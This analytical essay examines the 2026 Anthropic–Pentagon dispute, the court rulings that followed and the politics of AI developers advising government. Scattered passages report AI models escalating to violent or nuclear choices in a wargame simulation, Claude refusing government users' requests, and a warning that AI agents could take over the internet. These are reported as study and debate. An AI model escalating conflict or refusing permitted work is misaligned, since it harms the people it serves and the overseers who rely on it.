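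Google's history also suggests that the Pentagon will work with companies that limit the work they do for it. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Four years later, with the pledge still in place, it won a share of a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

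Companies may also select themselves by deciding whether to seek defence work. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer. He concluded that its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. His work predates the 2025 contracts, and firms hostile to military work may have been less willing to take part, but his findings suggest that procurement rules kept out more companies than objections to military work did. No leading American developer refused all military work in 2025, so nobody could compare the access of developers that accepted it with that of developers that refused.

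### Does the framing weaken the case for regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that companies and governments cite rivalry with China as a reason to remove safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He disputes all three. As evidence that leads don't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that racing without oversight would make countries less safe by putting dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, into more hands.

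His criticism fits OpenAI's submission closely. Lehane wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that their burden could therefore undermine national security. That argument would apply to almost any rule that binds only American companies, however useful the rule.

It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic used the same framing to argue for oversight. In its March 2025 submission, the company reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear. Anthropic concluded that the government needed the means to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, and should make testing compulsory given strong enough evidence of serious risk. In July it also opposed blocking state AI laws while Congress had failed to set a national standard.

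An AI company that argues in terms of national security makes some advice harder to give. The activist scientists in Rubinson's account gave up their moral case against nuclear weapons in a similar way. A company that accepts an American lead as the goal can ask for safety tests to protect that lead. But if it later concludes that everyone, including the United States, should slow down, it will be arguing against a goal it helped to promote.

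Abiri's figures don't fully rebut Amodei's argument, because they measure how well models perform, while Amodei is concerned with how many chips each country will have when AI becomes much more powerful. Countries' models can come to perform about equally well even if their chip supplies remain unequal. But the narrow gap in performance weakens the case for giving up safety rules to gain a few months.

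### Does it feed a race?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's own security interests. Nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so he thinks a country that wins the race to build it could lose control of it and be no better off than the loser. Amodei's suggestion that a temporary American lead could become permanent also gives China good reason to hurry to prevent that lead, whatever he intended.

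In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more concerned about the partnerships themselves. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They expect the partnerships to bring the most advanced models into military systems. They cite an experiment in which researchers told five language models to act as the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. Such simulations can't show how a military would use a model under human command, but they are a reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop arms control, perhaps starting with exchanges of information between rival states, because no one can yet verify limits on AI the way inspectors can count missiles.

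Safety-focused developers argue that the threat from rival countries' AI is real, and that democracies would have no answer to it if they alone held back. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that nuclear deterrence might not protect a country whose rival had much better AI, because that AI could find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He also does not expect defences against drones or cyberattacks to hold unless the defender has comparable AI.

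Some specialists outside the companies share this concern. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Nicholas Generous, Brian Cook and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos compare the cost of human and automated codebreaking research. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year. Each idea costs about $1.4 million and will probably fail. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new methods for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worthless, but where answers are easy to check, a country needs only one method that works. They recommend closer partnerships between AI companies and national security agencies, from which their own laboratory would probably benefit.

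These arguments support the view that AI matters to national security, which Abiri accepts, but he disagrees with the companies about the remedy. Amodei answers the charge of feeding a race by arguing that denying chips to China would give democracies a lead of several years, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. But the US government would have to agree to use its lead that way, and the aim Trump set in January 2025 was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance.

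## What happened to Anthropic's access after it refused the Pentagon's terms?

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement, a security clearance and models running in classified systems. By early March, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the officials were punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

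### The two uses Anthropic refused

Most of the known facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed emails, memoranda and sworn statements filed by both sides. Anthropic gave military users looser rules than its commercial customers, letting them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. The Pentagon worked within those limits for about two years, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

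In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about them by email and exchanged draft wording.

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He wrote it seven weeks before the break, so it is good evidence of the government's aim. From then on, at the latest, Anthropic was opposing a settled policy.

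Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. That was advice on means, and the Pentagon could test the claim. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, lawmakers who let officials look up scattered records may have assumed that nobody could combine them for millions of people. This objection was closer to advice on ends, because it would have held even if Claude had worked perfectly.

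Anthropic also made its advice a condition of sale, which most advisers can't do. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, but they could not stop the government from building it, and both later helped. If Anthropic had given its warnings and then signed, it would have been in much the same position.

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel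 companies to supply what it needs.

### The orders of 27 February and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, though agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out.

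A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. On its face, his order would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

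The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the agency that oversees housing finance also began cutting off Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the orders. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who gave four reasons why the risk had grown. The first was that Anthropic had insisted on limits that went beyond the law, and the second was that it had asked for a role in approving operations. The third was that it had used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The fourth was that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. The first reason was plainly about the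 contract and the third about the company's public statements.

The other two depend on disputed conversations. Michael later said that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought wider control. The complaint about operations referred to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Before the break, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

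The talks continued after the designation. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He was still trying to buy from Anthropic, which makes it hard to believe that he expected the company to sabotage its models. It suggests that he saw the designation partly as a way to put pressure on the company.

No agreement followed. That same day The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about the agreement between them. He also told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, so the article can't have caused it, but it may have made a settlement harder.

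### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). OpenAI later revised the agreement to add explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

The agreement supports two explanations. The Pentagon replaced a supplier that resisted its policy with one that would sign, as the selection theory predicts. But if it accepted limits from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic must have been about something more specific, perhaps the wording. A limit on uses that are already illegal is compatible with "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude some uses that the law may allow. Amodei took this view of the agreement's safeguards, which he called "safety theater" in his memorandum, but he was describing a competitor that had just replaced his company.

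The speed of the replacement also fits the prediction that dissenters are easier to remove when the government has substitutes. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

### The case for government control

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary with the Senate's consent, and both answer to the public and Congress for what the military does, whereas Amodei answers to Anthropic's board and investors. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and a clause that allows all lawful uses leaves those limits in place. A supplier that adds its own limits is making military policy without having been elected to do so. If Anthropic thinks the law on surveillance is out of date, it can ask Congress to change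 it.

The practical argument is that commanders need to know what their tools will do. An officer defending a base against a swarm of drones has no time to call the supplier. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), two of the three appeal judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A supplier that has two limits may also want a third later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

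Testing may not remove these doubts. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. The ally principle implies that a buyer in that position could reasonably drop a supplier that disagrees with it about war, even if it didn't want to punish anyone.

Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon decides how to fight, but it argued that it knew where its own product was unreliable and that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended Anthropic's supposed veto without any designation. Lin likewise wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's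 *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Rabi had raised much the same objection at Oppenheimer's hearing.

The government replied that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because defence contractors also build Claude into the products they sell to the military. This is a real difficulty, but Lin found that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already let officials keep a supplier out of subcontracts. The argument for government control therefore strongly supports the Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It gives weaker support to the designation, and none to stopping the Treasury from using Claude.

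### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws at about the same time, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology that federal agencies buy. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the first law, along with the orders of 27 February, in an ordinary federal court in California, but challenges to a designation under the second go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

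Section 4713 defines the risk more broadly than Section 3252. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do so or may "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or deny its use.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
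| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Did the law allow the designation? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Why did officials act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

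Lin blocked all the measures on 26 March while the case continued. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. Her order left the military free to move to other AI companies by lawful means, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After that, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under one law, even though the company had protection under the other.

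In her final ruling, Lin held that Anthropic was not an adversary in the sense Congress meant. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government had also abandoned its most alarming claim, made by Michael, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other model whose workings are opaque.

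The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on a different danger, the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude itself. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The model could therefore fail during an operation even if nobody at Anthropic intervened. The law covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, so the judges did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile.

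Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence from past refusals is thin. In California, the government relied most on a case involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The two military limits were also only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Any developer's model may refuse a task unexpectedly, so the Pentagon must have singled out Anthropic at least partly because it distrusted the company.

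Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the action, so she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The court split 2 to 1 on whether the exclusion was lawful, and only the two judges in the majority ruled on the motive.

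The judges' rulings only partly matched the party of the president who appointed them. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed to the appeals court, sided with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Associated Press expected the government to contest her August ruling as well.

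### A contract term or criticism?

Both courts could be right about the statutes, since a supplier can be "any person" without being an adversary. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging what the same officials did in the same week.

Katsas and Rao relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI in democracies. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion.

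Lin noted that Anthropic's two limits had existed for years, while officials praised its work and gave it clearances. Nobody in the government had called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and both attacked the company's attitude and ideology.

The timing can't show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the designation, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Hegseth's threat is better evidence. Two days before that statement, he told Anthropic that it had to accept the clause to avoid the designation. Press coverage of the dispute had already begun and may have made him angrier, but he did not ask the company to stop talking.

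Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing, because the government argued in a later court filing that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. That inference is weak, because Michael was still offering Anthropic a contract the day after the designation, and government lawyers wrote the filing months later.

The claim that criticism played no part is also too strong. Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his four reasons for the increased risk, and elsewhere in the memorandum he cited its public statements as grounds for distrust. Katsas and Rao treated Hegseth's insults as rhetoric surrounding a business dispute. That is a fair reading of Hegseth's social media post, but Michael's memorandum was an official assessment for the designation under section 3252.

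The courts also applied somewhat different tests. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, and Lin found that it had not. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When officials have mixed motives, a company can win under the first test and lose under the second on much the same facts.

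The two courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether Claude could remain in the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also considered Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no legal authority to impose. These two bans are the best evidence of punishment. A dispute over how the military uses Claude can't explain why a housing regulator would have to stop using it.

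The evidence as a whole suggests that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the clause, and that the government went as far as it did in large part because it wanted to punish the company. The most useful comparison would be a company that refused the clause and said nothing in public, but there doesn't seem to be one, since Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

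Even Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech in themselves, as Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the appeal ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also supported Anthropic.

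### Mythos and the return to the White House

Other parts of the government began to consult Anthropic again within weeks. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and gave some of them access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together.

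News reports at about that time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department, so an agency under Hegseth was reportedly using the model while he defended his designation in court.

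Lin's order of 26 March made these contacts easier by suspending Trump's ban, but it did not oblige anyone to meet Amodei or use Mythos. The officials wanted what the model could do, which fits the prediction that scarce skill protects a dissenter. In February Hegseth could replace Claude with a competitor's model within hours, but in April the government apparently had no equally good substitute for Mythos, or at least did not want to wait for one.

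### The Commerce Department's controls in June

On 12 June another department, Commerce, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. During the dispute, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly replaced Amodei in the talks with the administration. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked."

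Lutnick's remark suggests that Anthropic got its models back by doing what he had asked. That would be adaptation, but it would support the idea that a government keeps advisers who tell it what it wants to hear only if Anthropic had changed its advice, for example by agreeing to stop criticising chip sales to China. Tightening security at the government's request would change only how the company handles a product. Lutnick's remark doesn't show that Anthropic changed any of its opinions.

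OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, so the pressure on both companies probably had more to do with the power of the new models than with Anthropic's views on war. But the government asked OpenAI, whereas it compelled Anthropic.

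The change of negotiator is the best evidence that personality mattered. Hegseth had attacked Amodei by name, and the leaked memorandum had insulted the Pentagon. But the models returned after the company had both changed its negotiator and done what Commerce asked, so nobody can tell how much the new negotiator helped. The change also did not repair relations with the Pentagon, which said again in November that it was still excluding Anthropic.

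### Which explanation fits?

The facts support four explanations to different degrees.

| Explanation | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for agreement | Hegseth promised "a better and more patriotic service", and Michael cited hostile publicity | The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy through 2025 |
| Contract dispute | Hegseth's threat depended on one clause, and talks continued after the designation | The bans on civilian agencies and on contractors' unrelated business |
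| Personality | The insults on both sides, and the reported change of negotiator | The Pentagon had demanded the clause since autumn 2025, before the public quarrel |
| Divided government | The White House and the NSA worked with Anthropic while Hegseth excluded it | Trump's own order applied to every agency |

The contract dispute best explains why the break came when it did, but it does not rule out selection, because the Pentagon had made agreement with its policy a condition of doing business. Whether a supplier could stay depended on accepting the clause, regardless of what it said in public. This is the requirement version of the claim, applied to contract terms instead of advice. The case also fits the prediction that dissenters are most at risk after a change of policy, since Anthropic had kept the same two limits from the beginning and only the Pentagon's demands had changed.

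Personality mattered less than the real disagreement between the two sides. Lin found the private negotiations respectful, and Michael was close to an agreement even after Hegseth had publicly declared his decision final. Mutual dislike may still have prevented a settlement in March.

What Anthropic lost depends mostly on which part of the government is considered. It opposed a settled aim of the Pentagon and lost its access there. With the White House, it lost access in February but was back in talks by April, without giving up either of its two limits. With the Commerce Department, it lost the use of its best models for less than three weeks and regained it after doing what the department asked. Trump had written that the government would "not do business with them again", but within two months his officials were discussing how to work with the company.

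## Would an AI developer's access survive advice against government priorities?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused to let the military use Claude in two ways. A developer can also oppose a government by objecting in private, by lobbying in public for laws that officials don't want, or by calling for limits on AI progress itself. Officials have different reasons to mind each. A refusal denies them something they want to use. Private advice does them little harm, because they can ignore it. Lobbying can defeat them in Congress or in a state legislature. A call for limits conflicts with American dominance, the main aim of Trump's AI policy since January 2025.

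Most of the evidence is about refusal, and almost none is about private advice. Anthropic argued privately with Pentagon officials for months and kept its contract during that time, but the argument was about a refusal. Other things executives tell officials in confidence become public mainly when a quarrel leads someone to leak them, so the known cases probably make private dissent look more dangerous than it is.

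### Lobbying for laws the White House didn't want

The administration had made its dislike of AI regulation public before Anthropic lobbied against its position. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* in June, calling it too blunt and asking for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

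Anthropic can't take much credit for such a lopsided vote, since state officials from both parties had also objected. The company did not visibly lose access over its stand, and the Pentagon announced a contract with it 13 days after the vote. But the Pentagon had no particular stake in state AI laws, so the contract is weak evidence of how the White House felt.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that made developers of the largest models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The governor signed it that month. On 14 October David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is a company gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening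 states into passing laws that hurt start-ups.

SB 53 is a poor example of what Sacks described, because its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His broader worry, that a small company might have to follow fifty different sets of state rules, was more reasonable. Amodei responded a week later by listing the company's points of agreement with the administration, including its work for the Pentagon, and defending its support for SB 53. Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had approved Claude for use across federal agencies. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so Anthropic's lobbying had not changed his aim.

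Anthropic then put money into the dispute, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Axios called the company an outlier in the industry and reported that a rival network, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. When the super PAC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align itself with Sacks's views on regulation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Brockman and his wife gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC.

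The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic's donation. The disputed contract clause explains the timing better than the donation does. But an official who already resented Anthropic's lobbying had less reason to compromise over the clause, so the effects of its lobbying and its refusal are hard to separate.

Anthropic later drafted its own federal AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates criticized the bill because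 they thought it was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

This bill could be read as adaptation, since it asked for less than many of Anthropic's allies wanted and partly accommodated the White House on state laws. But Anthropic had opposed blocking those laws only while there was no national standard, and a sponsor who needs votes from both parties may ask for less than it wants. Anthropic also has a motive that Rabi and Bethe never had, because the law would apply to its own products. Earlier drafts might show whether the company softened the bill, and for whom.

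### Asking everyone to slow down

On 1 September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic again. The next day Tom Brown, the co-founder who had repaired the relationship, publicly praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Ten days after that, Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. He warned that without a slowdown, AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Finley, 2026, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*). The essay's timing suggests that keeping its restored access was not Anthropic's main concern.

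Altman and Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns, but Trump did not share them. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him complaining about "negative forces" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that China would overtake the United States if Congress rushed to regulate. Trump later called the campaign a conspiracy that helps China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent two years telling officials that the rivalry with China mattered most, and officials now used that argument against them.

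Amodei and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead, so they disagreed partly about means. In *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026), Trump puts the American lead at around 18 months and says he wants to keep it. Amodei had long argued for using part of any lead to be more cautious. But Trump treated speed as an end in itself, or close to it, so Amodei came closer than any leading developer had before to telling him that his goal was wrong.

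Amodei's access improved. On 27 September, two days after an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, he had dinner at the White House, his first one-on-one meeting with Trump. *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei's opponents had sent the White House a document accusing him of "deep Democratic ties" and citing the Pentagon dispute as proof that he distrusted the President. On 29 September he returned for lunch with Brockman, Musk and the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

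This counts against the requirement version of the claim, at least for the White House. Amodei had publicly opposed a settled aim and Trump had attacked him by name for it, yet Trump then gave him more of a hearing than before. It helped that several of Trump's other guests agreed with Amodei, since if Trump had shunned everyone who wanted a slowdown, he would have had few leading developers left to consult.

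Amodei's influence is harder to find. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that on the day of the lunch Trump promised he would "never stifle" AI. Trump also announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology. Amodei's essay had asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, so he may have helped to shape the accord. But Trump could have signed it without changing his mind. Johnson had already said that companies should take the lead on safety, and Trump presented the accord as "self-policing" that made legislation unnecessary.

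### The limits proposed by OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the common measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a large sample, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it 1/5 would have 5. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some milestone.

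On 30 November Altman and Brockman extended the idea to AI far beyond human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits agreed among developers, with safeguards required before each step up. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

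Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. A limit on loss alone would also be easy to game and would push developers to put more effort into the later stage.

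These proposals haven't yet tested the government's tolerance. They are requests for other companies to act, and Sacks had already told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed permission. OpenAI also had goodwill to draw on, since its president had given so much to the President's supporters. The companies will test that tolerance if they agree on a limit and reach it, because they would then be holding back models the government may want. That would be closer to what Anthropic did to the Pentagon than to giving advice.

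### What a company has that a physicist lacked

Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, who observed that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. A weapons physicist needed the government's laboratory to do his work, but Anthropic and OpenAI own their models and earn most of their money outside the government.

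Paying customers give an AI developer a better alternative to government support than most advisers have had. But they protect the developer only if the government can't interfere with its sales to them. In February 2026, the government's orders threatened Anthropic's commercial sales as well as its Pentagon contract.

A leading model is scarce, as Bethe's skill was, but for months rather than decades. A developer can therefore object most safely just after releasing a model nobody else can match, such as Mythos in April 2026.

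Courts also help. Oppenheimer could only ask the Commission that had suspended his clearance to restore it, while Anthropic got a judge's order 17 days after it sued. A judge can restore a company's right to sell but can't make a president listen to it. A company can also use its capital to pay for lawyers and election campaigns, which can win it allies in Congress. Such spending also gives officials grounds to treat the company's advice as partisan, as the document about Amodei did.

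A company, unlike an individual adviser such as Oppenheimer, can send different people to speak to officials. While Amodei warned of catastrophe, Brown could praise the administration's policy on data centres, and officials who disliked one could deal with the other. But having several representatives makes it harder to say what the company's advice is, and officials may hear only the part they like.

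A developer's employees also push it not to adapt to government priorities. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), companies have offered some AI researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and these researchers have pressed executives for stronger safety measures. OpenAI's president, Brockman, dropped plans to give a further $25 million in political donations. Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a super PAC set up partly to oppose the network he funds. A company that kept quiet to please the White House might lose employees it can't replace.

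However, the government can hurt a company in ways it could never hurt a physicist. DuBridge could run Caltech whether or not anyone in Washington consulted him. A developer that has offended officials still needs contracts, workable export rules, and permission to build and power data centres. Officials can also take its models off the market, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

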